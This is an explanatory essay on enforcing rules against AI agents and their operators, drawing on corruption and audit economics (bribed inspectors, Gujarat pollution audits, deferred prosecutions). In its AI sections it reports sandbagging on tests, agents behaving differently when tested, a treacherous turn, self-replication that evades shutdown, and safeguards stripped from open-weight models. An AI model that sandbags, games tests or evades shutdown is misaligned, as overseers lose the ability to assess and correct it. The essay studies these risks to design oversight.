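The simplest policy is to fine the people behind an AI agent instead of penalizing the agent. A Canadian tribunal took this view in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite the case in *Law at the Speed of AI* and argue that operators can no longer claim to be surprised when an agent causes harm. Enough agents have publicly exceeded their instructions that this kind of harm is foreseeable, even if the particular act was not.

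Developers can also be sued. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. They report that the state accuses OpenAI of testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about safety.

Arbel and colleagues object that even a careful operator cannot foresee or supervise everything an agent decides, and that an agent under constant supervision is hardly worth having. They ask what would happen if a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage and the law could punish only Walmart. The employee knows his own plans and can prevent the crime by not committing it.

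Strict liability is a possible response, since it makes the operator pay whether or not it was careless. An operator who cannot predict an agent's decisions still chooses how many agents to run, on which tasks and with what permissions. If each harmful act costs it money, it has a reason to keep agents away from tasks where mistakes are expensive. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage companies from using agents at all if they cannot manage or insure the risk. For some dangerous tasks, not using agents may be the right outcome.

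Strict liability works only if there is somebody to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If volunteers around the world wrote its code, a victim may find no person or company to hold responsible.

### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a credential that accompanies an agent and links it to a record, such as the name of its operator. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, discusses the idea. Arbel and colleagues count that paper among the proposals that could provide thin identity but not thick identity.

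Software companies have already built part of what is needed. The Agent2Agent Protocol, for example, standardises how agents communicate, and other systems check whether an agent has permission to use a service. Blycha and colleagues point out that such tools can show that someone authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the authorisation was valid. They propose a system that would register each AI agent to an identified legal person and check the agent's actions against the applicable law as they happen. They list empirical validation among their open questions, so the system's practical value is still unknown.

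One objection to registration is that people with the most to hide will avoid it or present false credentials. Starting a new instance of an agent is far easier than stealing a person's identity. Honest users also have a reason to stay hard to trace, because anyone who runs an agent risks being sued.

Arbel and colleagues would therefore also require businesses and platforms to check the credentials of the agents they deal with, much as banks must check who their customers are. Those that failed to check could share liability for the harm. This should work against an agent that needs a bank account or a platform. It would do less for a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, who has no chance to check its credentials first, and this is one reason Arbel and colleagues want registration to be compulsory.

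### Giving the agent something to lose

A ship's owner may be hard to find, living abroad behind a chain of shell companies, so maritime law has long let courts arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's working capital or "arrest" its software. The agent would need a stable address, such as an official registration or a cryptographic key, where claims and sanctions could reach it. Software is harder to hold than a ship because another copy can be running elsewhere, so the capital looks like the better target.

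Arbel and colleagues develop this into the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and a public register would record its owner. A secret digital key would authorise its actions. The AI that held the key could issue more limited permissions to other instances, for example letting one spend up to $100 and another only read settings. Whatever an instance did with a valid permission would legally be the company's act, even if the instance was not behaving as intended.

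The A-corp solves the arithmetic problem by pooling the agents' money. If every instance in the waste plant spends from one account, the enforcer does not need to know which of them dumped the waste. The account loses 400 whenever the enforcer detects dumping, so the expected penalty returns to 160.

A penalty on the company deters the AIs inside it only if they act as though its losses were their own. Arbel and colleagues expect them to, because almost any goal requires money and computing power. An AI manager would give wide powers only to AIs that shared its goals, and would watch the rest. Companies that gave power to the wrong AIs would waste their assets and close, leaving those that behave like a single agent. This argument rests on an analogy with ordinary companies, and no one has tested it on a working A-corp. Competition removes a badly run company only after it fails, which may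 be too late for anyone it has harmed.

An A-corp can also be judgment-proof, like a factory that cannot pay its fine. The proposal makes this more likely by giving owners limited liability, which means they normally lose no more than they invested. An owner could also withdraw the assets as dividends. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay when a company is badly underfunded or hides a fraud. A register could also require a minimum deposit, which in the example would be 250.

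Insurance could replace the deposit, as long as the premium rises with the company's record of violations. The insurer should attach that record to the registered company and its owner, because an operator could otherwise escape the increase by renaming an agent after an accident and buying a new policy.

Some critics fear that owning property would make a dangerous AI more dangerous. It might behave well while it accumulated wealth and then turn on people once it was strong enough, which safety researchers call a treacherous turn. Arbel and colleagues answer that registered assets are visible and courts can seize them, whereas an AI without legal property would look for resources in less visible ways. An AI that can prosper lawfully also has more to lose by rebelling. This is a good reply as long as courts can still seize the assets.

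### Cutting off compute and access

Computing power, usually called compute, is the one resource every AI agent needs. A stolen copy of a model's weights can't run without it, and Arbel and colleagues compare such a copy to DNA in a test tube. They expect sellers of compute to prefer registered A-corps, because courts would enforce their contracts. Licensing compute would give governments similar leverage over agents.

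An operator can restrict an agent without shutting it down, for example by withdrawing its permission to spend money while letting it finish other work, or by cutting its network connection. Blycha and colleagues describe a system from the chip company NVIDIA that confines each agent to a closed environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine any agent that tries to leave. Such tools prevent harm even if the threat of using them doesn't deter anyone.

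Kolt doubts that the people who build and use agents will want to include sanctions that could cost them business. He adds that agents more capable than humans may become impossible to disable. Blycha and colleagues, citing research that Anthropic published in October 2026, warn that models may soon be able to replicate themselves without access to a datacentre, which would weaken a cloud company's threat to refuse service. Each copy would still need hardware, so refusing it space in large datacentres might limit how many copies could run.

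### Rewards in training and sanctions afterwards

Even a sanction that reaches the right agent may not deter it. Kolt notes that what motivates an AI agent may differ greatly from what motivates a person or a company. Arbel and colleagues reply that a sanction can deter an agent that feels no fear, as long as the agent chooses actions that advance its goal and knows that the sanction would set the goal back. They offer an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. Their reasoning applies best to agents with lasting goals, because a fine can't set back an agent whose only goal was to finish a task it completed months earlier.

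Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris, the economists who wrote *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, ask what a designer can achieve when she knows neither an agent's preferences nor its capabilities. The agent first reports what it is like, for instance through its performance on a test, and then acts under the schedule of rewards to which she has committed herself. Its total payoff is

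u(a, θ) + R(x, a, θ)

Here a is the agent's action, x is its report and θ is the state of the world. The first term, u, is how much the agent values the outcome for its own reasons, and R is the reward the designer adds. The designer can in effect forbid an action by setting R to minus infinity. A capable agent can fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but a weak agent cannot fake an ability it lacks.

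In the sandbagging example, the designer needs only the power to permit or forbid actions, and she uses the test to decide how much freedom to allow. If more capable agents also have preferences closer to hers, she can do as well as if she had known everything about them from the start. If more capable agents have preferences further from hers, testing does not help, and she should permit every agent the same actions.

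Another example, on peer discipline, requires much stronger assumptions. Each agent reports on the others, and the designer rewards accurate reports. She then adds rewards that offset the agents' own preferences and make obedience their best choice. If the agents' beliefs about one another differ enough, she can bring about any outcome she wants. The result assumes that she can raise rewards without limit and at no cost to herself.

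Two more examples depend on control of the rewards. In one, the designer links competing agents' rewards, so that what one agent does changes what the other gains from its next step. In the other, the designer writes a menu of rewards for a stronger AI, and a weaker AI chooses from it. With the right menu, the stronger AI does what the designer wants, even if she does not know the weaker AI's biases.

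Free and unbounded rewards are a reasonable assumption during training, when a reward is a number that the developer's software calculates. A penalty of 4,000 then costs no more to impose than one of 400. Once the agent is at work, a court or regulator has to take away something real, and the ceiling on penalties returns. It also cannot decide how much that loss matters to the agent. The enforcement condition therefore needs two extra factors:

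p × q × w × f ≥ g

As before, p is the probability of detection, f the penalty and g the gain from breaking the rule. The new factors are q, the probability that the penalty reaches the right agent, and w, the weight the agent gives to each unit of loss. If the penalty always reaches the right agent (q = 1) but the agent gives losses only half weight (w = 0.5), the expected penalty is 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 × 400 = 80, and the rule fails just as it did when half the penalties missed the right agent. If w is zero, no fine can deter the agent.

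Training avoids this difficulty because a reward changes the model's weights, making similar behaviour more likely in future, whether or not the model values the reward. But the developer can't be sure what the model has learned. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a puppy whose owner scolds it for urinating in the living room, and which may conclude that the bedroom is allowed. They suggest training AIs as participants in A-corps, so that those that ignore the company's legal losses score badly. In the formula, this would raise w before the agent deals with any regulator.

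### Obeying the law without the threat of punishment

A developer could also try to train an agent to obey the law whether or not anyone would punish it. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues call this *Law-Following AI* in their 2025 article of that name. Kolt connects it with a debate in legal philosophy. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised readers to look at the law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about what will happen to him. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought this left out people who use legal rules as standards for judging their own conduct. An agent that used the law this way would treat the factory's waste even if there were no chance of detection.

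Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI the world's financial data, all its laws and the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find loopholes that nobody else would notice or even understand. Fines cannot deter an AI from using these loopholes, because it has broken no rule. An AI agent might, however, respect the purpose of a law that it could easily evade.

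Developers cannot easily tell whether the training has worked. AI agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a measure without achieving its aim, and they often recognise tests and behave differently in them. A developer could therefore end up with an agent that obeys the law only during tests. Kolt mentions early benchmarks for insider trading, deceptive marketing and copyright violations, and reports that in some cases telling an agent to follow the law improves its behaviour. He suggests using AI systems to test each other's compliance, though that requires a reliable tester.

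He also suggests that governments require developers to give the law a prominent place in the documents that guide their models. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude did not include legal compliance among its absolute limits. Existing law would need some adapting for AI agents, since crimes often require a "guilty mind". One solution is to ask whether the same conduct by a human would be illegal. Statutes in California and New York already use similar wording for certain risks.

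Trained obedience can prevent violations that no inspector would detect, but only while the training remains intact. Arbel and colleagues point to a case in which users removed most of the safeguards from a copy of a model whose weights OpenAI had published. When someone runs a model altered in this way, the developer's training offers little protection, and the most practical target for a penalty is the person running it.

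## Keeping inspectors and auditors honest

Every penalty discussed so far, whether it falls on a factory or on the operator of an AI agent, depends on somebody reporting the violation. An inspector who finds a factory dumping waste can report it, in which case the factory pays a fine of 400, or take a bribe to keep quiet. Any bribe between 0 and 400 leaves both of them better off than an honest report, as Polinsky and Shavell (2001) point out in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*. If they settle on half the fine, the expected penalty drops to 80 and the rule no longer deters dumping, even though the inspector catches as many dumpers as before.

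An inspector who demands a large bribe does less harm to deterrence than one who settles for a small one, because a bribe of 250 would bring the expected cost back to 100. Doubling the fine to 800 would also restore deterrence if the bribe doubled with it, but this isn't possible where the fine is already at its maximum.

Some corrupt deals fail without any action by the state. After a factory pays a bribe, the inspector can come back and demand more, and a factory that expects this won't pay in the first place. Polinsky and Shavell note that the inspector can get around this problem by giving the factory the evidence or agreeing not to collect any, and that an inspector who hopes for future bribes has a reputation to protect.

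An inspector can also threaten a factory that has done nothing wrong. Suppose she has a 0.12 chance of being able to frame a compliant factory, and takes 200 to leave it alone. The factory then expects to lose 24 if it obeys and 80 if it dumps, so dumping costs it only 56 more. Extortion weakens deterrence in the same way as honest mistakes by a court. In Polinsky and Shavell's numerical example, which combines bribery with extortion, the largest gain from an offense that the law can deter falls from $1,100 to $539.

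### Paying inspectors enough to refuse

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they have something to lose. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, a set of teaching slides, gives a short derivation. Let w be the inspector's wage, v the wage she could get in another job, b the bribe, and q the chance that her superiors catch her and dismiss her without the bribe. If she is honest she earns w. If she takes the bribe she can expect

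q × v + (1 − q) × (b + w)

Setting this equal to w and rearranging gives the smallest premium that keeps her honest:

w − v = b × (1 − q) / q

With a bribe of 200 and a one in four chance of dismissal, the premium is 200 × 0.75 / 0.25 = 600. An official who takes the bribe then has a one in four chance of losing 600 and a three in four chance of gaining 200, so her expected gain is zero. In Myerson's version, a disgraced official keeps the bribe, so the premium is the bribe divided by the chance of discovery, or 800.

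The wage premium can be spread over several years. An inspector who earns 100 a year more than she could elsewhere and expects to stay for six more years has 600 to lose, ignoring interest. In her last year she has only 100 to lose, so there is a reason to hold back part of her pay as a pension that she forfeits if dismissed.

A pay premium of 600 is enough to make the inspector refuse a bribe of 200, but the factory would pay up to 400 to escape the fine. Ruling out every bribe would therefore take a premium of 400 × 3 = 1,200. A smaller premium can still deter dumping. At 750, the inspector will not accept less than 250, and a factory that expects to pay at least that much four times in ten no longer gains by dumping. Higher pay can therefore restore deterrence by making bribes more expensive, even if it does not eliminate them.

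These premiums are costly, and many people would want a job that paid so far above the market. Becker and Stigler's answer was to make candidates pay a bond for the post. A candidate who pays 600 to become an inspector and then collects the premium ends up with no more than the market wage, but still has 600 at stake. In theory, the state could then supervise hardly anyone, since a large enough bond makes up for a tiny chance of being caught. The drawback, which Olken notes and Myerson's ruler illustrates, is that the state gains by dismissing people without cause.

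### When higher pay failed

Ghana doubled police salaries in July 2010, partly in the hope of ending bribery on the roads, but gave other officials no comparable rise. In *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang used records that lorry drivers kept between 2006 and 2012 on the route from the port of Tema to Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. The records cover more than 2,100 trips and about 45,000 occasions on which an official could have asked for money. Experts had checked before departure that each driver's papers were in order, so the payments drivers made look more like extortion than bribes to overlook an offence.

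After the pay rise the police took larger bribes. Compared with Ghanaian customs officers, they spent 19% longer asking for money at each stop, and the average payment grew by at least a quarter. They let 19% of lorries through free instead of 10%, but they also stopped lorries more often, and the number of bribes per trip did not change. A comparison with officials in Burkina Faso gave similar results.

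The evidence on the size of bribes is weaker than the evidence on effort, because over the longer period police and customs bribes were already following different trends before the reform. The result holds when Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang restrict the data to the years around the reform, where the earlier trends look alike. At the very least, it is hard to find any sign that doubling police pay reduced bribery.

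The premium formula explains part of this. Ghana raised pay (w) without raising the chance of dismissal (q). For a bribe of 200, an officer with a 1% chance of dismissal would need a premium of 19,800, so even a doubled salary may be far too small. But the formula then predicts no change in bribes, and they went up. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang suggest that officers judge their income against a target, and that the raise made them feel they were more important people who ought to have more. They also mention relatives who may have expected a share. Another possibility is that officers with more to lose stopped taking small bribes and held out for larger ones. That would explain why they let lorries through free, but not why they made more stops.

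In 1996, the city of Buenos Aires began a crackdown on corrupt purchasing in its public hospitals. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), whose results Olken presents, tracked what the hospitals paid for identical supplies. Prices fell by 14.6% while monitoring was most intense, and were still 9.7% below their old level after it slackened. Better-paid purchasing officers got lower prices only in the later period. This is roughly what the formula implies. No realistic premium is enough when nobody is checking, and hardly any is needed when dismissal is nearly certain (at q = 0.9 the premium is about 22), so pay matters when monitoring is moderate. However, hospitals did not set wages at random, so better-paid officers may have differed in other ways.

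There is also some evidence that officials think ahead, as the theory requires. Olken cites Niehaus and Sukhtankar's work on an Indian employment programme, in which officials stole less from one kind of project when they could soon steal more from another. They seem to have been protecting their jobs so that they could keep stealing later.

A short crackdown can have lasting effects if corrupt inspectors protect each other. Suppose a corrupt inspector's chance of being caught equals the share of her colleagues who are honest. With a bribe of 200 and a premium of 600, an inspector can expect to earn more by staying honest as long as fewer than three-quarters of the inspectors are corrupt. A department where 90% are corrupt will stay corrupt at this level of pay, but a purge that cut the share to 60% would not have to be repeated. The prices in Buenos Aires crept back up when monitoring slackened,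 though, so it would be risky to count on a lasting effect.

### Paying by results

Another way to compete with a bribe is to reward the inspector for each violation she reports. Becker and Stigler suggested letting private enforcers keep the whole fine. A dumper would then have to offer at least 400, the full fine, to match what the inspector would earn by reporting him, so a bribe would save him nothing.

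Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, observe that England relied on such bounties for centuries and gradually gave them up in the nineteenth century. They object that a bounty leads to too much enforcement. As Becker argued, a high fine lets the state save money by inspecting rarely. But if the enforcer keeps the fine, the state can't combine a large fine with a small inspectorate, because raising the fine from 400 to 4,000 makes each dumper worth ten times as much to catch, and enforcement firms will spend more on catching them.

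A smaller reward can also stop bribery if bribes carry their own penalty. Suppose the factory and the inspector each pay 400 if someone discovers the bribe, and the chance of discovery is 0.25. Together they expect to lose 200 in penalties. The bribe saves the factory 400, so a reward of at least 200 for reporting the factory is enough to make the bribe not worthwhile.

The trouble is that an inspector can earn the reward by reporting an innocent factory. If the chance of exposing a false accusation is 0.2 and the penalty for making one is 400, she gains from it whenever

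0.8 × reward > 0.2 × 400

A reward of 200 would end bribery, but any reward above 100 makes false accusations profitable for the inspector. Even if she never carries out the threat of a false accusation, she can use it to demand money. A higher reward raises the amount she demands, because she gives up the reward when she accepts payment. Polinsky and Shavell prove that in their model the best reward is always either the highest that does not make framing profitable (100 here) or the lowest that stops bribery (200). Which is better depends on the damage each kind of corruption does.

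They also conclude, to their surprise, that the state should punish bribery and framing as heavily as it can but not punish extortion. A penalty too small to stop extortion adds to what innocent people lose, and one large enough to stop it pushes the inspector into making the false report. This conclusion depends on the inspector's ability to frame people credibly. It seems wiser to limit that ability directly, for instance by having a second laboratory test the samples.

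In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) study an inspector who chooses how hard to look for pollution. The hope of a bribe gives her a reason to search, so a heavier penalty for corruption can increase pollution. Presumably this happens when the penalty reduces her profit from finding violations and nothing replaces it. Mookherjee and Png still conclude that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society should eliminate it. Polinsky and Shavell attribute this conclusion partly to an assumption that fines have no upper limit. They find that tolerating some bribery can be the lesser evil when fines are capped.

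Khan, Khwaja and Olken tested payment by results in the Pakistani province of Punjab in *Tax Farming Redux* (2016). They randomly assigned 482 property-tax units to one of three bonus schemes or to a control group. After two years, the units with bonuses were collecting roughly 10% more revenue. Most of the increase came from a small number of properties that collectors had begun to tax at their true value. Most owners in these areas paid no extra tax but reported higher bribes. The bonus had strengthened collectors' bargaining position, because a collector who earns a bonus on honest assessments will want a larger bribe for a dishonest one.

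The risk of false accusations also helps explain why most countries pay police a salary. Dharmapala, Garoupa and McAdams (2015), in *Punitive Police?*, add that officers paid per arrest would neglect unpaid work, such as checking whether a suspect is guilty. They argue that police forces can manage without bounties because they attract people who like seeing wrongdoers punished. Such people accept lower wages and are probably harder to bribe, but they need less evidence than most people to decide that somebody is guilty. Courts with strong protections for suspects keep that zeal in check. The argument is a theoretical model, but it suggests that the factory's regulator could sensibly have keen inspectors gather the evidence and someone else decide the case.

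### When the polluter hires the auditor

Many regulators leave inspection to private auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit yearly audits since 1996, and until recently each plant chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, an auditor could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of anyone who filed a false report.

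*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the regulator on 473 plants. Half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then remeasured a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the least accurate quarter of auditors getting 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half getting 52,500.

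To check how honest auditors were under the old system, the engineers also took measurements at a sample of plants that had kept it. Auditors had reported that 73% of these plants emitted particulates, a common air pollutant, at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The engineers found only 19% in that range. Auditors had reported 7% of the plants above the limit, but the engineers found 59%.

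Bunching below a limit can have innocent causes. Plants may clean up only as much as the law requires, or the industry may have persuaded the regulator to set a limit that most plants can barely meet. In either case the engineers would have found the same cluster, but they did not. Across all pollutants, 44% of the engineers' readings exceeded the limit, and the auditors hid about two-thirds of these violations in their reports. If the factory in our example had such an auditor, its probability of detection would fall from 0.4 to about 0.14 and its expected penalty would fall to 56.

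Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully on plants that had not hired them, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the result. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator tends to punish hardest. Honest reports had an effect because plants faced a real threat of punishment; about one in ten had its utilities cut off in the year before the experiment.

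Duflo and colleagues changed all the parts of the reform together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could collect a generous fee and still take side payments. With checks alone, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors get hired again. The bonus also avoided the main danger of paying per violation, because it rewarded accuracy, and inventing violations departs from the engineers' readings just as hiding them does.

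According to 3ie (2019), which funds impact evaluations, the regulator's leadership approved a similar system in 2012, with random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and put it into effect in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* likewise credits the experiment for the reform. The researchers provided the fund in the experiment, but a permanent scheme needs a permanent source of money.

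### Honest audits that lead nowhere

Even an honest audit may not lead to punishment. In *Monitoring Corruption*, a 2007 study of village road projects in Indonesia, Olken randomly chose villages where the probability of a government audit would rise from 4% to 100%, and told them so before building began. To measure theft, his team dug samples out of the finished roads, priced the materials, asked villagers what they had been paid, and compared the resulting estimate with the village's accounts. The team also built four short roads to learn how much material is normally lost during construction.

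In villages without the extra audits, about 28% of reported road spending was missing, compared with about 19% in audited villages. The size of the difference is uncertain, and it is statistically significant in some analyses but not others, but it reflected more sand and gravel in the roads, not just tidier accounts. Officials still stole nearly a fifth of the money even when an audit was certain.

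Bribery of the auditors is probably not the reason, since their scores rose and fell with those of Olken's own engineers. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were usually breaches of procedure, such as a missing receipt or a contract awarded without written bids, which are suspicious but do not prove theft. In terms of the enforcement condition, the probability of inspection was 1, but the probability of punishment was still low.

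Some officials also switched to a form of corruption that the auditors didn't examine. The auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who had worked on it, and in audited villages relatives of local officials became more likely to get paid work on the project. Olken and Pande (2012), in *Corruption in Developing Countries*, also find in the wider literature that corruption responds to incentives, but that the effect of a reform often fades as officials find other ways to be corrupt.

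### Auditors of AI developers

An AI developer that hires an outside firm to test its models is in the same position as a plant in Gujarat before the reform. The auditor wants to be hired again, and a warning that delays a profitable release could cost the developer far more than the audit fee. The wage premium then discourages honest reporting, because it makes people loyal to whoever can dismiss them. An auditor who earns 600 more from this client than from any other could lose that 600 by displeasing it.

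Anyone judging whether Illinois's SB 315, or California's AB 1405 and SB 813, would protect the public from bought audits should first check who chooses the auditor, sets the fee and can end the contract. If the developer controls all three, requiring the auditor to be independent or certified adds little. Gujarat had certified auditors, limits on repeat business and penalties for false reports, but most violations still went unreported.

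In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. An evaluator who is present during training has a better chance than a visiting one of seeing how the model behaves when no test is scheduled. Plants in Gujarat knew the date of each audit and could run their filters that day, and a developer could likewise prepare a model for a scheduled test.

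The arrangement also makes the evaluator more dependent on the company, which controls the building, the computers and perhaps the evaluator's next job. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Their own results are more hopeful, since auditors changed their reports when their incentives changed. But relying on an evaluator's character would be unwise if the company can end the posting at any time. A voluntary promise is worth more if an outside body selects the evaluators for a fixed term and pays them from a fund that all developers pay into, and if the evaluators can report to a regulator without the company's permission.

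Copying the Gujarat scheme in full would be harder. Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors, and Gujarat had 42 firms in the first year of the experiment. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, and some of them also want to work with the developers. Rechecks are more promising. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model, without telling the first team in advance which ones. This would catch invented or selective results, although two honest teams may disagree about how dangerous a model is, unlike two engineers measuring smoke with the same instrument.

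A second team would also miss whatever the audit leaves out. The Indonesian officials hired their relatives because nobody was checking the payroll. A developer that faces strict tests before release may be tempted to do its riskier work with internal models that no auditor examines, so auditors should be able to choose what to inspect.

### Signs that an audit has been bought

None of these signs is proof, but each is a good reason to measure again with someone the audited company did not choose.

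- Results bunch just below the limit. For an AI model this could mean test scores just short of the level at which the developer would have to add safeguards.
- The audit costs less than the tests would. Plants in Gujarat paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for audits, while the work at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000.
- The same auditor is more lenient with clients that hired it than with clients that a regulator assigned to it.
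- Auditors who report violations lose the client, and their replacements find nothing.
- An unannounced recheck gives worse results than the audit, and the errors nearly all favour the client.

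## Punishing organisations that others depend on

Even when an honest inspector proves that a factory dumped its waste, the enforcer may not want to impose the full penalty. Suppose the full penalty of 400 would force the factory to close, and the closure would do 1,000 of damage to its workers, its suppliers and the town it heats. The enforcer settles for 150 to keep it open. A factory that foresees this has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 150 = 60, which is less than the 100 it saves by dumping, so it dumps.

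If the factory had believed it would face the penalty of 400, it would have treated its waste, and nobody would have paid a fine or lost a job. But once the factory has failed to treat its waste, imposing the penalty does more harm than good. This is a commitment problem like that of the ruler who promises to return an official's bond, but even a well-intentioned enforcer faces it.

### Why a sensible enforcer backs down

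Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate the problem using the example of houses on a flood plain. A government wants nobody to live there, so it announces that it will build no dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be the government's best choice, so they build there, and army engineers then build the dams.

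In the formal version, x₁ is what people do first, x₂ is what they do later, π₂ is the government's later policy and S measures how well society does. The best plan made in advance takes account of this term:

∂x₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The first factor measures how much people's early choices respond to the policy they expect, and the bracket measures how much those choices matter to society. By the time the government chooses π₂, x₁ is already fixed, so a government that picks the best policy available at that moment leaves the term out. In the factory's case, the missing term is deterrence. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, since a government can make this mistake even when it weighs all the future effects of its decision.

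An enforcer who deals with many factories has some reason to be tough, since closing one may deter others. If each act of dumping does 160 of harm, closing a factory must prevent at least seven other acts to justify the 1,000 of damage the closure causes. The threat need not be certain to deter a factory. If the factory expects the full penalty four times in ten when caught, and the settlement otherwise, it expects to pay 250 on average, just enough to deter it.

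Leniency also makes it profitable for an organisation to become indispensable. A factory that the town comes to depend on lowers its expected penalty from 160 to 60 without treating any waste.

### Too big to fail and too big to jail

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is the usual example of a punishment that went too far. It had destroyed documents about its work for Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Prosecutors indicted the firm on 7 March 2002, and a jury convicted it after a six-week trial (Brickey, 2003). According to Ainslie, in *Indicting corporations revisited*, the fine was only $500,000, but Andersen agreed to stop auditing public companies, which in effect closed its business. Ainslie adds that about 28,000 people lost their jobs in the United States alone. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

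Banks raise a similar problem when they run out of money. An organisation is too big to fail if its collapse would do so much damage that the government will rescue it. In 2008, after the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers froze credit markets, Congress authorised up to $700 billion to support the financial system. A government can promise not to do this again, but the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that the public judges such promises by what policymakers did last time.

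A large bank can borrow more cheaply if lenders expect the government to rescue it. In an invented example, a bank has a 2% chance of defaulting each year, and lenders would lose half their money if it did. They will want an extra 1% in interest to cover the risk. If they think the government would step in three times out of four, they need only 0.25%, so a bank with debts of 1,000 saves 7.5 a year. If reforms then halve the chance of default, the saving falls to 3.75, even though lenders still expect a rescue in three defaults out of four. A smaller gap in borrowing costs therefore doesn't prove that lenders believe a government's promise not to rescue banks.

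Critics use "too big to jail" for an organisation that prosecutors will not try to convict because a conviction would harm others. The best-documented case is HSBC, a British bank whose American arm let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee that the committee did not officially adopt, uses internal Treasury emails to reconstruct the decision not to prosecute. By September 2012 the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecution. Britain's finance minister then warned the Federal Reserve that prosecuting such a bank could spread financial panic. British regulators said that even a threat to HSBC's American charter could cause a global disaster.

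In November, Attorney General Eric Holder gave HSBC until the 14th to accept a "take-it-or-leave-it" settlement without a conviction, but the two sides negotiated until 11 December. An early draft said that executives who failed a compliance review would lose their bonuses, while the final version said only that senior executives could lose them. HSBC admitted the violations, paid about $1.92 billion and accepted five years of supervision, and prosecutors charged none of its employees.

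Nobody seems to have known how much damage convicting HSBC would do. David Cohen, a Treasury official, testified that the Justice Department had asked for an assessment and that the Treasury could not offer a meaningful one. HSBC would not have lost its charter automatically, because the banking regulator would first have had to decide whether to hold a hearing. If the agencies had agreed beforehand that the bank could keep its charter after a guilty plea, much of the danger might have disappeared.

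In March 2013 Holder told the Senate that the size of some banks made it "difficult for us to prosecute" them. In May he said he had been misunderstood and that "Banks are not too big to jail." The emails fit his first statement better. But they come from the Treasury, so they are indirect evidence of what prosecutors were thinking, and Holder's political opponents wrote the report.

### Deferred prosecution

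HSBC's settlement was a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but drop them after a set period if the company pays a penalty, reforms itself and commits no further offences. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charges. Garrett (2023), in *Cleaning Up the C-Suite*, traces the practice to a 1974 law meant to help first-time and juvenile offenders avoid a criminal record. Judges have almost no say over corporate agreements, and appeal courts have overruled judges who tried to review them.

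These agreements can still be expensive. Shirley's *Crime and Punishment* (2023) gives the example of Walmart, which agreed to pay $137 million in 2019 to settle a foreign bribery case and estimated that its investigations and compliance reforms had cost more than $900 million. But each agreement relies on a threat to prosecute if the company breaks the terms, and it is hard to see why the company should fear that threat if prosecutors have already avoided a conviction because it would do too much damage.

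Prosecutors have often given large companies another chance. *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a 2019 report by the campaign group Public Citizen, found 38 companies that faced new federal criminal cases after signing an agreement with prosecutors, and 24 of them received at least one more agreement. Common Dreams' *Turns Out 'Tough on Crime' Is Only for the Poor* (2019) adds that 36 of the 38 had appeared on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies.

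Most of the companies that American prosecutors settle with are small. When Brandon Garrett, a law professor, launched his registry of corporate prosecutions, large public companies accounted for 350 of its 3,028 settlements, or 12%, according to AALS's *UVA Law Professor Launches Corporate Crime Database*. The number of prosecutions also depends on who is in office. Garrett (2020), in *Declining Corporate Prosecutions*, counted 71 financial institutions and 34 public companies prosecuted in the last twenty months of the Obama administration, but only 17 and 13 in the next twenty months, under Trump. Total penalties fell from $14.15 billion to $3.4 billion, although a few very large cases can swing the total.

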